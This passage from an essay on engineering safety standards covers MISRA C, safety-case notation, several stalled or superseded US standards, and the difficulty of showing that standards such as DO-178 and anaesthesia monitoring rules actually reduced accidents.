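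The third edition takes the same approach to human factors and artificial intelligence. It limits requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, about seventeen years after the second edition.

### MISRA's rules for writing code

The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, or MISRA, is a British group of carmakers, suppliers and engineering consultants. It published general guidelines on vehicle software in 1994, but it is much better known for MISRA C, a set of rules for programmers that first appeared in 1998. C is a programming language that gives the programmer close control of a machine and does little to prevent mistakes. One of the rules concerns the curly brackets, or braces, that group instructions together. Imagine that a programmer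 wants a heater to start only when the vessel is below its temperature limit:

```
if (temperature < limit)
    record_temperature();
    start_heater();
```

The indentation suggests that both instructions depend on the temperature, but C ignores indentation. Without braces, only the first instruction after the condition depends on it. The heater therefore starts every time the program reaches this point, however hot the vessel is. Mistakes like this are easy to make when someone adds a line to code that used to have only one instruction there. The MISRA rule requires braces around the instructions that follow a condition, even when there is only one of them:

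```
if (temperature < limit)
{
    record_temperature();
    start_heater();
}
```

A program can check for missing braces, so a rule like this is easy to enforce. Researchers have separately studied whether following the whole set of rules reduces faults, which is harder to establish.

The MISRA C rules may have come largely from outside the motor industry. In *New paper on MISRA C*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, clayton (2018) relays an account from Owen Morgan, who wrote a C coding standard for the telephone company BT. BT's main concern was portability, meaning that code should work the same way on different machines. In 1997 Morgan was a consultant for Programming Research, which sold software for checking code, when a carmaker sent him a draft guideline to review. He thought it was "somewhat behind the leading edge" and sent back the BT standard as an alternative. Four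 months later, the BT standard came back to him for review under the title "MISRA C Version 0.1". Programming Research then adapted its checking tool to the rules.

This is a second-hand recollection from two decades later. In the same exchange, Jones (2018), who had done some consulting work on the BT document, confirmed that it existed. His copy ran to 184 pages and was marked "Not to be shown outside BT". He did not confirm how it reached the carmakers, but he rejected the idea that MISRA had set out to provide world-leading guidance. In his view, MISRA "were paid to write a guideline document", which appeared at the right time and was vague enough for any tool company to claim to support it.

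That explanation is unkind, but it fits the rules' spread to makers of trains, aircraft and medical devices. A rule about braces is hardly specific to cars, and a company that had built a tool to check the rules could sell it to anyone who wrote C. The description of MISRA's mission that Jones disputed covers "both embedded control systems and standalone software" and does not mention vehicles.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club and the notation from York

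The Safety-Critical Systems Club began in 1991 with sponsorship from Britain's Department of Trade and Industry and its engineering research council. The government had set up a working group on safety-related software in 1988. Bloomfield and Bishop attribute that group's motivation to "a desire to anticipate and forestall hazards" rather than to existing dangers. The Club has funded itself since 1994 through subscriptions and events. Redmill, who had edited the EWICS guidelines, became its co-ordinator, and HSE and two professional societies joined its steering group. The Club has held a symposium every year since 1993.

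The Club had no product to defend, and speakers at its meetings sometimes bluntly criticized the standards many of them used. At the 2017 symposium, EEJournal reports, one speaker called most standards "unverified hypothesis" and another said they rested on experts' agreement instead of evidence. Others complained that the interests of drafters' employers could influence a standard, and that companies tended to treat conformity as box-ticking.

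Engineers can respond to that last complaint with a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Bloomfield and Bishop sum up the idea as "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". In 1997 a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, became the first to require a safety case specifically for software. IEC 61508 had no such requirement.

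Long safety cases are hard to follow in prose. Researchers at the University of York worked on a way to draw them as diagrams, which Kelly described in his 1998 doctoral thesis as the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle. Lines lead down from it to smaller claims that together support it, often through a parallelogram that explains the strategy for dividing it up. Circles at the bottom contain the evidence. Other symbols record the context in which a claim holds.

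For the heated vessel, the top goal might be that the trip will cut off the heater in time. Kelly's 2008 paper summarises a method by a colleague, Weaver, for dividing up a claim that software will not fail to act. The engineer shows that:

- every possible path through the program ends in the command to cut off the heater;
- no other software can prevent this;
- the program has the resources it needs;
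- the computer will actually run it.

Analysis of the paths through the code supports the first claim, and analysis of the computer's timetable supports the last. If a claim has no evidence, the diagram makes the gap obvious. DO-178B does not contain this kind of argument.

According to Bloomfield and Bishop, by 2010 Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was the dominant approach in British defence, and Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, had included an introduction to it in its guidance on safety cases. Without an agreed definition of the notation, two companies may draw the same argument differently. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) now maintains that definition as the GSN Community Standard.

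Bloomfield and Bishop had doubts about relying on diagrams. They thought context and assumptions were often too complicated for boxes and lines, and that in practice engineers had little guidance on which claims to make. They developed a competing approach that leaves more of the argument in words, and their company sells software for writing safety cases. Their criticism about the lack of guidance applies to both approaches, because a neat diagram can present a weak argument as easily as a strong one.

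## Which working groups were blocked, overtaken or ignored?

The boiler code, the driving levels, the medical device standards and DO-178 all found users, so they cannot show on their own why some documents find users and others do not. Manufacturers sat on all of those committees, for example, but their presence explains little if they also sat on committees that failed. Four American documents that fell short, and a fifth whose prospects are still uncertain, allow a rough comparison. They are probably not typical failures, because groups that give up before they have a draft leave few records. The failures that can be studied are mostly the ones that got furthest.

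### Employers stop a standard on strain injuries

Lifting, awkward postures and repetitive work can injure muscles, tendons and joints. In 2003 the president of the American Society of Safety Engineers said that these musculoskeletal disorders accounted for more lost days among American workers than any other cause of injury, according to FMLink's *ASSE commends NSCs efforts to form workplace ergonomic guidelines* (2003). The National Safety Council had been trying to produce a voluntary standard on these disorders since about 1990. It was the secretariat of ANSI's Z365 committee, so it ran the committee and answered to ANSI for its procedures.

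The committee had members from business, labour, universities and professional societies, according to ISHN's *ANSI takes a crack at it* (2001). In early 2001 it opened a draft guide for managers to public comment. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had just published a binding ergonomics rule, but Congress rescinded it in 2001. The draft received 80 to 90 comments, and ISHN's *Where's the voluntary ergonomic standard?* (2001) describes the committee working through them one by one.

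After the committee finished a final draft, the National Coalition on Ergonomics, an industry group, and 18 other industry organisations appealed to ANSI. They argued that the committee was unrepresentative and that the Council had broken ANSI's procedural rules. ANSI's appeals panel ruled in their favour. The Council received the decision on 7 October 2003 and resigned as secretariat on 29 October, according to EHS Today's *NSC Abandons Voluntary Ergonomics Standard* (2003). It had spent $531,000 on the standard and said the ruling would have added significant costs. ANSI's director of procedures, Anne Caldas, said another organisation could apply to take over, but that without one there would be no standard.

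Nobody took over as secretariat and the project ended, but the appeal was not the only reason. The Council's president, Alan McMillan, said its board had told the staff in February 2002, twenty months earlier, to give up the role. In EHS Today's *Is the NSC Stepping Back from Workplace Safety?* (2003), he complained that lawsuits had made it more expensive to be a secretariat, while free copies on the internet had reduced the sales that used to pay for the work. Union members of the committee were angry. Dave LeGrende of the Communications Workers of America thought the Council wanted to move closer to corporations "because that's where the money is". McMillan called the idea that the Council was retreating from workplace safety "absolutely untrue".

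The main obstacle was the cost to employers of redesigning jobs. Employers also had reason to fear even a voluntary text, because a court or a regulator can later rely on it. The ruling came only after thirteen years of work because the industry groups appealed against the finished draft. Their reported grounds were procedural, so the ruling does not show that the science behind the draft was weak.

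Industry opposition does not always succeed. In 2007 five construction trade associations appealed against a standard on musculoskeletal disorders in their industry. ANSI's panel unanimously found no merit in their complaints, according to ISHN's *ANSI rejects appeal to withdraw construction industry MSD standard*. It also found that the standard's secretariat, the American Society of Safety Engineers, had followed ANSI's procedures.

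### SAE's 15-second rule

When navigation systems reached the dashboard, drivers could type in an address at motorway speed. In about 1996 an SAE subcommittee began to consider which functions should work while the car was moving. Its members came from universities, carmakers and navigation companies. SAE used money from a federal programme to pay Paul Green, a human factors researcher at the University of Michigan, to do the background work. The sponsors expected an easy job because they thought researchers had already studied drivers entering destinations on the road. Green knew of no such study in the open literature when he started.

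He therefore had to build the case from related research. Green (1999), in *Visual and Task Demands of Driver Information Systems*, reported that only Japan recorded crashes involving navigation systems. Its police had counted one death and 58 injuries in the first half of 1998. Green projected about 21 deaths and 2,100 injuries in the United States in 2007 if nobody restricted data entry. Entering a destination took one to two and a half minutes. Drivers spent about 80 per cent of that time looking away from the road and left their lane almost once per attempt.

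Counting lane departures requires a working device and a car or simulator, which engineers may not have until it is too late to change the design. Green found that lane departures rose with the time a driver spent on the task, and that both rose with the time the same task took in a parked car. The subcommittee chose the parked time, called static task time, as its measure. Existing guidelines suggested a limit of about 10 seconds, drivers' preferences suggested 5 to 10, and existing designs suggested 15 at most. Green later defended the rule in *Potential Expansion of the 15-Second Rule*, explaining that drivers entering data look away from the road for 60 to 75 per cent of the task. In a 15-second task, they therefore look away for roughly 10 seconds, in which time a car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers about 200 metres.

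The result was J2364. Under its January 2000 draft, any navigation function that a driver can use while the car is moving "shall have a static total task time of less than 15 seconds". The limit does not apply to voice control or passengers. An earlier draft specified a test in which ten people aged 55 to 65 would practise five times in a parked car before the timed attempt.

#### One address against the limit

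A companion document, J2365, lets engineers estimate the time without test users. They break the task into key presses and decisions, and add up a typical time for each. Green (1999), in *Navigation System Data Entry*, used his own office as the example, 2901 Baxter Road in Ann Arbor. On the device he chose, the driver scrolls through lists with a four-way key. His times for a young driver are:

- 2.29 seconds to search a menu, and 2.20 for any other decision;
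- 1.55 seconds to press the enter key;
- 1.71 seconds for the first press of the scrolling key, 0.69 for the second and 0.47 for each one after that.

The calculation below applies these times to his example. It assumes that the driver makes no mistakes, never waits for the screen and takes every shortcut when changing the house number. It also counts only 15 of the streets the driver has to scroll past to reach Baxter Road.

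| Step | Calculation | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find "street address" on the menu and select it | 2.29 + 1.55 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Read the top of the city list | 2.20 | 2.20 | 6.04 |
| Scroll down six cities to Ann Arbor | 1.71 + 0.69 + (4 × 0.47) | 4.28 | 10.32 |
| Check the city and select it | 2.20 + 1.55 | 3.75 | 14.07 |
| Jump to the streets beginning with B | (2 × 2.20) + 1.71 + 0.69 | 6.80 | 20.87 |
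| Scroll down to Baxter Road | 1.71 + 0.69 + (13 × 0.47) | 8.51 | 29.38 |
| Check the street and select it | 2.20 + 1.55 | 3.75 | 33.13 |
| Change the number from 3299 to 2901 in ten presses and select it | 2.20 + 1.71 + 0.69 + (8 × 0.47) + 1.55 | 9.91 | 43.04 |
| Choose the quickest route | 2.29 + 1.55 | 3.84 | 46.88 |

The driver has used 14 of the 15 seconds before starting to enter the street, and the whole task takes more than three times the limit. For drivers aged 40 to 55, Green multiplied the key-press times by 1.4, so they need about 17 seconds to get through the opening menu and select the city. Under the rule, the maker would have to lock address entry while the car is moving. Calling up a stored destination takes about 10 seconds, so it could stay available.

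#### The regulator tests the rule

NHTSA sponsored the first test of the rule. Tijerina, Johnston and colleagues (2000), in *Driver Distraction with Wireless Telecommunications and Route Guidance Systems*, asked ten drivers aged 55 to 69 to do fifteen tasks, first in a parked car and then on a test track. The researchers counted a task as disruptive if at least two drivers crossed a lane line at least twice while doing it. The rule classified nine of the fifteen tasks correctly. It wrongly passed one disruptive task, tuning an AM radio, and wrongly failed five tasks that were not disruptive, including all three that used voice control.

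The researchers measured how well parked time separates disruptive tasks from harmless ones. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Green replied that Tijerina and colleagues had tested the rule on tasks it was never meant to cover. Without the phone, radio, heating and voice tasks, seven remained. All seven involved entering a destination by hand, and the rule had correctly failed every one. He was right about the scope, but the quickest destination entry took about 40 seconds in a parked car, and most took well over 100. Tijerina and colleagues pointed out that a limit of 30 or 45 seconds would have worked about as well. The test therefore supports a ban on entering addresses while driving, but offers almost no evidence for setting the limit at 15 seconds.

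They also criticised Green's chain of reasoning, in which parked time predicts time on the road, which in turn predicts lane departures. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.7, which is high for this kind of research. The correlation between the two ends of the chain can then be anywhere in the range

(0.7 × 0.7) ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51,

or from about zero to one. On the track, parked time explained 27 per cent of the variation in lane departures, and time on the road explained 43 per cent.

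The SAE committee was divided. Supporters thought an imperfect rule was better than none while manufacturers were putting increasingly complicated devices into cars. Opponents thought designers would work to meet a number that had little science behind it. They could also point out that nobody had shown an epidemic of crashes from navigation systems. Green argued that the rule had already taken nearly four years, and that waiting another four to broaden it would put drivers at unacceptable risk.

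#### The carmakers' document takes its place

SAE did publish the rule, but the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the trade association of the twelve largest carmakers in the American market, produced 90 pages of voluntary guidelines in 2006. When NHTSA (2012) proposed federal guidelines on distraction from built-in devices, it started from the Alliance's document. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act gave NHTSA a duty to use applicable voluntary consensus standards, but the agency said it knew of none, in a passage that Mondaq reproduces. NHTSA also included limits based on eye glances, which the SAE subcommittee had assumed would be too difficult to measure.

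The rival document was the decisive obstacle, and J2364's narrow scope made it easy to replace. NHTSA wanted guidelines for electronic devices in general, while J2364 covers only navigation. The 2015 edition, SAE International's *Navigation and Route Guidance Function Accessibility While Driving* (2015), added a second test method, which interrupts the user's view of the device, but found "no compelling data" for extending J2364 to other systems. J2364 also told carmakers to lock functions they wanted to sell, whereas J3016, from the same society, required nothing of them.

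The carmakers did not control the outcome either. They asked NHTSA to rethink its proposals, which were stricter than their own (GardnerWeb, *Carmakers Seek a Delay on Distraction Guidelines*). In April 2013, NHTSA issued its final guidelines, which are voluntary (NHTSA, 2013). SAE's method for estimating task times has lasted better than the rule it was meant to support, and *Estimating How Long In-Vehicle Tasks Take* (Green, 2024) added figures for how widely the times vary.

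### A software standard with few visible users

IEEE 1228 seems to have been ignored more than opposed. A committee of the IEEE Computer Society sponsored the work, and IEEE approved the standard on 17 March 1994 (IEEE, 1994). It specifies the minimum contents of a software safety plan, in which a developer explains how it will deal with dangerous software errors as part of the safety programme for the whole system.

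The standard is now "inactive-reserved", a status IEEE gives to standards that have gone ten years without a revision. There is little public evidence that anyone used it. A fusion project at Princeton kept a copy among its safety documents, so somebody thought it relevant, but this doesn't show that anybody wrote a plan from it. Companies rarely publish their safety plans, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign of neglect. The decade without a revision is a stronger sign, because a committee usually hears from users who find problems in its text.

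The most likely obstacle is that few people needed the document. Aircraft developers already had DO-178B, and IEC 61508 began to appear four years later with HSE's backing. Both covered much more of the work, so a developer who followed one had little reason to buy a separate standard on planning. However, IEEE lists an active project to revise the standard.

### A workstation standard that aged faster than its committee could work

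In the early 1980s, American employers were filling offices with computer terminals, and investigators who assessed them had to rely on European experience because the United States had no comparable standard. The Human Factors Society, now HFES, wrote one, *American national standard for human factors engineering of visual display terminal workstations* (1988), which ANSI accepted on 4 February 1988. Its 90 pages gave voluntary specifications for a seated operator's workstation, and the only input devices it discussed were keyboards.

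Offices soon had mice and colour screens. The society withdrew the standard administratively in 1998 and did not publish a replacement until 2007, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *HFES Publishes New ANSI Standard for Computer Workstations* (2008). The new edition covers more input devices and sets out four working postures for furniture designers to plan for. Ergoweb says more than 50 people worked on it and describes it as a 20-year project that succeeded against long odds.

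The clearest obstacle was the committee's slow pace, though such specifications also cost furniture and computer makers money, and a committee of that size has many interests to reconcile. A lack of users does not explain the gap, because the need was plain and people kept volunteering for two decades. Nor does a rival document. The committee wrote requirements for particular equipment, and the equipment changed before its members could agree on new ones. The same thing has happened again. HFES no longer maintains the 2007 edition as an American National Standard, according to its *Technical Standards* page, and HFES (2026) has drafted another. By contrast, SAE has published five editions of J3016 in less than thirteen years.

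### Human readiness levels, an open case

HFES has had a quicker start with a newer standard, HFES 400, which adapts NASA's technology readiness levels, a scale that defence and aerospace buyers already knew. NASA invented the scale in the 1970s to describe how far a technology has progressed from basic research to a finished system, but it does not cover whether people can operate the result. Advocates of a human equivalent often cite the Stinger missile, which took eighteen steps to fire and performed far worse when soldiers operated it than its designers had calculated.

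The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes another Army system that reached its users with incomplete task analyses, poor usability in key functions and no requirement that soldiers be able to carry it. Such a system can look finished on a scale that rates only its technology. The nine human readiness levels, which mirror NASA's technology readiness levels, rate how ready a system is for its users, so a manager can see when a design is far ahead of the work on how people will use it.

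According to *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, nearly 30 people from the Defense and Energy Departments, other agencies, industry and universities formed a working group in August 2019 to develop the Human Readiness Level scale and check whether it was useful, reliable and valid. Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories then led a writing committee of eleven, which started in September 2020. ANSI approved the standard a year later. After an ANSI audit, HFES had to make limited changes and put them out for public comment until January 2024.

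The best evidence of influence so far is that a large buyer, the Department of Defense, has adopted the standard. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced the adoption on 1 August 2025, and the standard is free to download. The announcement also cites an Army team that develops software for directing fire support, whose senior human factors engineer uses a design process that "aligns with" the Human Readiness Level scale. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a team that already worked closely with soldiers might have designed the software the same way without the standard.

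The journalist Censer reported that See, speaking at an aerospace conference in Orlando in 2026, predicted contractors would follow because the Pentagon would write the scale into their contracts. As the lead author, See has an interest in that forecast, but the mechanism has worked before, when buyers wrote the boiler code into their contracts.

The standard's weak point is how ratings are produced. In *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, Handley (2025) notes that the standard defines the levels but gives no process for producing the data behind a rating, relying instead on whatever policies an organisation already has. Two contractors could therefore give similar systems different ratings, and one under pressure to meet a deadline could choose the more generous rating. Handley, who was also in the 2019 working group, proposes a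 set of activities to fill the gap. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) extends the scale to systems that depend heavily on AI. See said that, outside the Pentagon, the FAA was researching how the scale might fit its existing processes, and NASA had started to think about how to use it.

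## Did the standards make anything safer?

The Defense Department's adoption of the human readiness scale shows that a large buyer found it useful, but not that soldiers make fewer mistakes with their equipment. The same gap exists in every case from boilers to flight software, because laws, contracts and certificates record a standard's adoption but not the accidents it prevented.

Serious accidents are often too rare to count. The safety trip on the heated vessel described earlier had to reach SIL 3, failing less than once in 1,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces figures from an annex to IEC 61508 for how much operating history would support such a claim for software. For 95 per cent confidence, the trip must work 30,000 times without a failure. If the heater's control system fails once in ten years, one plant would take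 300,000 years to produce that many demands, and 10,000 identical plants would take 30 years. Daniels and Tudor add that the count normally starts again whenever the software changes.

Standards also tend to arrive alongside new equipment, training and lawsuits, and regulators seldom exempt some firms from a rule so that researchers can compare them with the rest. Where only some firms follow a standard, those firms may simply be more careful. Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, raise this objection to claims that software standards have cut accident rates. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accidents, since results also depend on engineers' skill, tools and managers, and companies interpret the same text differently.

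### Anaesthesia: eleven accidents in a million operations

The best-known before-and-after count comes from anaesthesia. In the late 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, used a method from aviation accident research to show that human error was a major cause of preventable anaesthesia accidents. In the early 1980s the news media covered cases of injured patients while malpractice costs were rising. Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in October 1983, thought safer anaesthesia would solve both problems, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). He persuaded the society to set up a committee on patient safety and risk management.

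In October 1984 Pierce, Cooper and Richard Kitz, who chaired the hospital's anaesthesia department, hosted a symposium in Boston on preventable deaths and injuries. About 50 people from six countries came. In APSF's *Looking Back*, Pierce remembers loud debate, especially about monitoring equipment. Participants agreed most readily on definitions of outcome, morbidity and mortality. Pierce (2002) recounts in *1984 Symposium Launched APSF Idea* that the idea for the foundation came from this meeting and that its organisers met a year later in San Francisco.

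Harvard moved faster than the international group. Its malpractice self-insurer was asking how many major accidents were preventable, so a risk management committee in the anaesthesia department wrote minimum standards for monitoring patients. The department made them mandatory at its nine teaching hospitals in mid-1985. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) that no such standards had existed before, and that they had expected resistance but met none. The national society then produced its own monitoring guidelines, whose origin Pierce described in an ASA newsletter (2002).

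Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, used the files of the one insurer that covered the Harvard hospitals to count major accidents during surgery that were due solely to anaesthesia. He found 11 in more than a million operations between 1976 and 1988. In eight of them, staff had failed to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen, and he judged these preventable. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after the standards took effect.

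*The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review of the evidence, points out that the drop was not statistically significant. As a rough calculation, suppose the operations came at a steady rate, so that about a quarter of them took place after the change in mid-1985. Even if the standards had no effect, that quarter would contain one accident or none about 20 per cent of the time, and no accidents about 4 per cent of the time.

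A randomised trial would provide the missing control group, but accidents would still be rare. The same review cites a trial of 20,802 patients, in which about a quarter of one accident would be expected at Eichhorn's rate of about 11 per million operations. The standards probably helped, because monitoring gives early warning of the failures that caused most of the Harvard accidents. But the insurer, the new foundation and the publicity were also pushing anaesthetists to take more care in the same years, and the accident count cannot separate their effects from those of the standards.

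### Boilers and medical devices

Boiler explosions were common enough to count, but Cook's national figures cover the years before the ASME code, so they cannot by themselves show whether explosions fell afterward. States adopted the code at different times, so a historian could use late adopters as a rough control group and compare their explosions per boiler with those of early adopters.

Such a comparison would still have to allow for the insurers' inspections. The code applied mainly to new boilers, so old ones would have kept exploding for years after a state adopted it. A single disaster can also distort the figures. The toll from the Brockton explosion alone was more than a tenth of the national toll in a typical year.

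The engineering argument for the boiler code is much stronger than the statistical one, because an engineer can check a boiler's factor of safety by bursting one. A process standard has no equivalent test, so it is harder to show that standards made software and medical devices safer.

The FDA's recall study from around 1990 could serve as a baseline for medical devices, but repeating it would not settle whether the standards made devices safer. The 1996 design controls required companies to look for design faults, and a company that looks harder may recall more devices, at least at first. The FDA also enforced the rule weakly for years, so a count starting in 1996 would mix companies that had changed their methods with others that had not.

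Usability tests give more direct evidence. If nurses stop resetting a pump that has air in its line after designers change its message, the new message will probably prevent some of the same mistakes in hospitals. Such results support the process for individual devices, but they don't show how many injuries were avoided overall. The question of safety hardly arises for SAE's levels of driving automation, which set no requirements.

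### Which MISRA rules point to real faults?

Faults in code are far more common than accidents, so researchers can count them. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied a project at the chip maker NXP to write software for a card that let a phone receive television. The study was possible because the engineers were not following a coding standard. If they had been, they would have removed the rule violations before anyone could study them.

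The researchers ran a checking program on 214 versions of the software and followed each violation of the MISRA C rules from one version to the next. They recorded whether an engineer later changed or deleted the line containing the violation to fix a known fault. Such fixes touched 17 per cent of all the lines in the project's history, so a program picking lines at random would find one that was later fixed 17 per cent of the time, and a useful rule should do better.

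The code broke 72 of the 141 rules. Boogerd and Moonen report that nine of these rules located faulty lines significantly better than chance, and that 29 never pointed to one. The most convincing rule had 258 violations, 26 per cent of them on lines that engineers later fixed. Another had 817 violations, about 1 per cent of them on such lines.

Even nine may be too many, because four of those rules had only two violations each, one on a faulty line and one elsewhere. Two lines picked at random would include at least one faulty line about 31 per cent of the time, so the evidence for those four is weak.

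The researchers also considered the risk that fixing a violation would introduce a new fault, which an earlier study by Adams had put at about 15 per cent for any correction. At that rate, fixing violations of 61 of the 72 rules would have been more likely to add a fault than to remove one, so enforcing the whole standard might have made this software worse.

This argument applies to cleaning up existing code. A team that follows MISRA C from its first day doesn't have to rewrite anything, and the study cannot show how many faults the rules would have prevented for such a team. The researchers also treated every violation left at the end of the project as harmless, although some may have marked faults that nobody had found yet.

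Boogerd and Moonen repeated the work on a larger and more mature NXP television product in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009). This time ten rules were significant predictors of where faults lay. Releases with more violations per line did not have more faults per line, and one rule accounted for 83 per cent of all violations. Both projects came from the same company and neither controlled a vehicle. Still, the results favour choosing a short list of rules from a company's own fault history over enforcing all of them equally.

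### Extra tests on a satellite

Some people in the aviation industry complained that MC/DC, the test coverage that DO-178B requires for Level A software, cost a lot and found few errors, but companies did not publish their test results. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried it on the program of about 6,000 lines that pointed HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA.

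They first wrote tests from the requirements, as DO-178B asks. These found several errors, including a threshold that was 1,000 times too large. Then they measured which parts of the code the tests had missed and wrote more tests to satisfy MC/DC. The gaps were mostly in code that handled errors, and filling them revealed further mistakes:

- The programmers had changed how the software recorded whether the solar panels were open, but had not updated every part of the code. The software therefore used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier simulations.
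- When the software selected an invalid magnetometer, an instrument that measures magnetic fields, the code meant to handle the problem crashed.
- A fault in one sun sensor made the software discard the readings from all of them. This was reasonable during a brief interruption, but not if a sensor had failed for good.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 per cent of the testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that MC/DC had found important errors that a lower level of coverage would have missed. Their details support a more modest claim, because the one problem that only MC/DC could reveal would have done no damage. Decision coverage, the less demanding criterion that DO-178B sets for Level B, would also have caught the mistake about the solar panels. They reply that this was luck, because it depended on the programmer having used "or" instead of "and" in that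 decision.

Only 11 per cent of the decisions in the satellite's program had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC and decision coverage are identical. The satellite was therefore a good test of whether to measure coverage at all, but it could show little about whether MC/DC is worth more than decision coverage. Dupuy and Leveson warned that one project could not settle the question.

### The accident record and the 737 MAX

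Supporters of DO-178 rely mainly on the accident record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) wrote that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that no loss of one in passenger service had been attributed to software failure. He called this "a comforting and surprising result". When he and Tudor returned to the subject in 2022, there were 27,000 jets, and they made the narrower claim that no such loss had been attributed to DO-178 software failing to implement its requirements correctly.

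The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show why the narrower wording matters. One aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 (Daniels, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, 2020). Both had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by adjusting the trim. According to Daniels and Tudor, the code met its requirements. Those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after the failure of a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

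The FAA's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) listed safety issues that included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to reset and repeat its command, and the amount of trim it could apply. An international panel of regulators had already examined the certification in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that the FAA had delegated too much of the oversight to Boeing.

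Daniels and Tudor describe two earlier accidents of the same kind. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw. Its ground spoilers and thrust reversers had deployed late because the software was required to wait until both main landing gear legs were carrying weight. In 2007 another A320 overran at São Paulo after the pilot had pulled only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. The requirements were written on the assumption that both would be at idle or in reverse.

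DO-178 does not cover the safety of the whole system, so these accidents do not show that it failed at its task. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are now the main weakness.

The good safety record is also hard to credit to DO-178 alone. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) thought the approach seemed effective, but he also thought the industry's safety culture, experience and conservatism might explain part of its success. Daniels adds that pilots have sometimes compensated for software problems. When an air data unit failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

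Daniels also cites a comparison by Andy German, who ran automatic checks on avionics code for a military transport aircraft. German found no significant difference in the number of anomalies between Level A and Level B software. An anomaly is not necessarily dangerous, but the result gives little support for the extra work that Level A requires.

### A plan for testing the standards

Daniels wrote his paper for a workshop that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA organised in May 2014. Their argument was that anyone who relies on a standard without knowing whether it works is running an experiment, and that without careful data collection the experiment is unplanned. They began with the word "works", because the people at the workshop used it in several senses:

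- Following the standard reduces the uncertainty about a claim, such as that the software meets its requirements.
- It makes developers less likely to make certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them.
- It teaches good practice, or keeps incompetent developers out of the business.
- It gives certifiers a way to insist on a safer design, even if the text proves little by itself.

Which evidence counts depends on where the benefit comes from. If it comes from the certifier, an experiment in which students follow DO-178 will not detect it. Several participants believed that the best teams would build safe software without any standard. If they are right, a study of those teams would show no benefit either.

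Graydon and Holloway also separate the text of a standard from the way companies apply it and from the usual combination of techniques, which they call a recipe. They compare several ways of gathering evidence. Researchers can measure the overall effect, as Daniels did with accidents, but the result includes everything else that affects safety. They can test one part at a time, as Dupuy and Leveson did, though a technique may work differently in combination with others. They can check whether a new edition solved a problem in the old one, but the new edition may have created other problems.

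The remaining approach is to test something that must be true if the standard works. McDermid proposed asking whether each higher level in a standard reduces uncertainty more than the level below it. He would start with expert review, then try experiments with students, and use company data only if the earlier results justified the effort. He suspected that some standards, such as the European railway software standard EN 50128, would fail. Passing such a test would not prove that a standard works, because the standard could be missing something that nobody has thought of.

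Daniels suggested a more practical experiment with an existing open-source program. One team would check the program to Level D. Another would check it to Level C and then do the additional work for B and A. Counting the defects found and the effort spent at each stage would show what each level adds.

The main obstacle is that the useful data belong to companies, which worry about competitors and lawsuits. Graydon and Holloway suggested that a trusted intermediary could collect the data and remove the names. They also proposed that employers let engineers volunteer as experimental subjects, just as they already let engineers review papers. Finally, they proposed that committees define what it would mean for their own standards to work.

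Later work has covered only parts of this plan. In 2021 Osborne, Nicholson and Hawkins published an empirical study of the impediments to an "as desired" model of software safety assurance. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which people looked for 48 errors planted in the designs of six car functions. Manual review, a commercial checking tool and a tool based on mathematical proof each found all 48. The proof tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and was 60 to 80 per cent faster. However, Tudor's company makes that tool, and the trial compared techniques rather than standards.

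Specialists still disagree about what operating history can prove. Daniels and Tudor argued that common statistical models give too much confidence in software that has run for a long time without failing, because its surroundings and internal state keep changing. Littlewood and Strigini disputed this in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. In February 2025 a contributor to *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, again cited the operating history of civil aircraft as evidence for DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway had called that argument unconvincing a decade earlier.

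## Who gets their way inside a standards committee?

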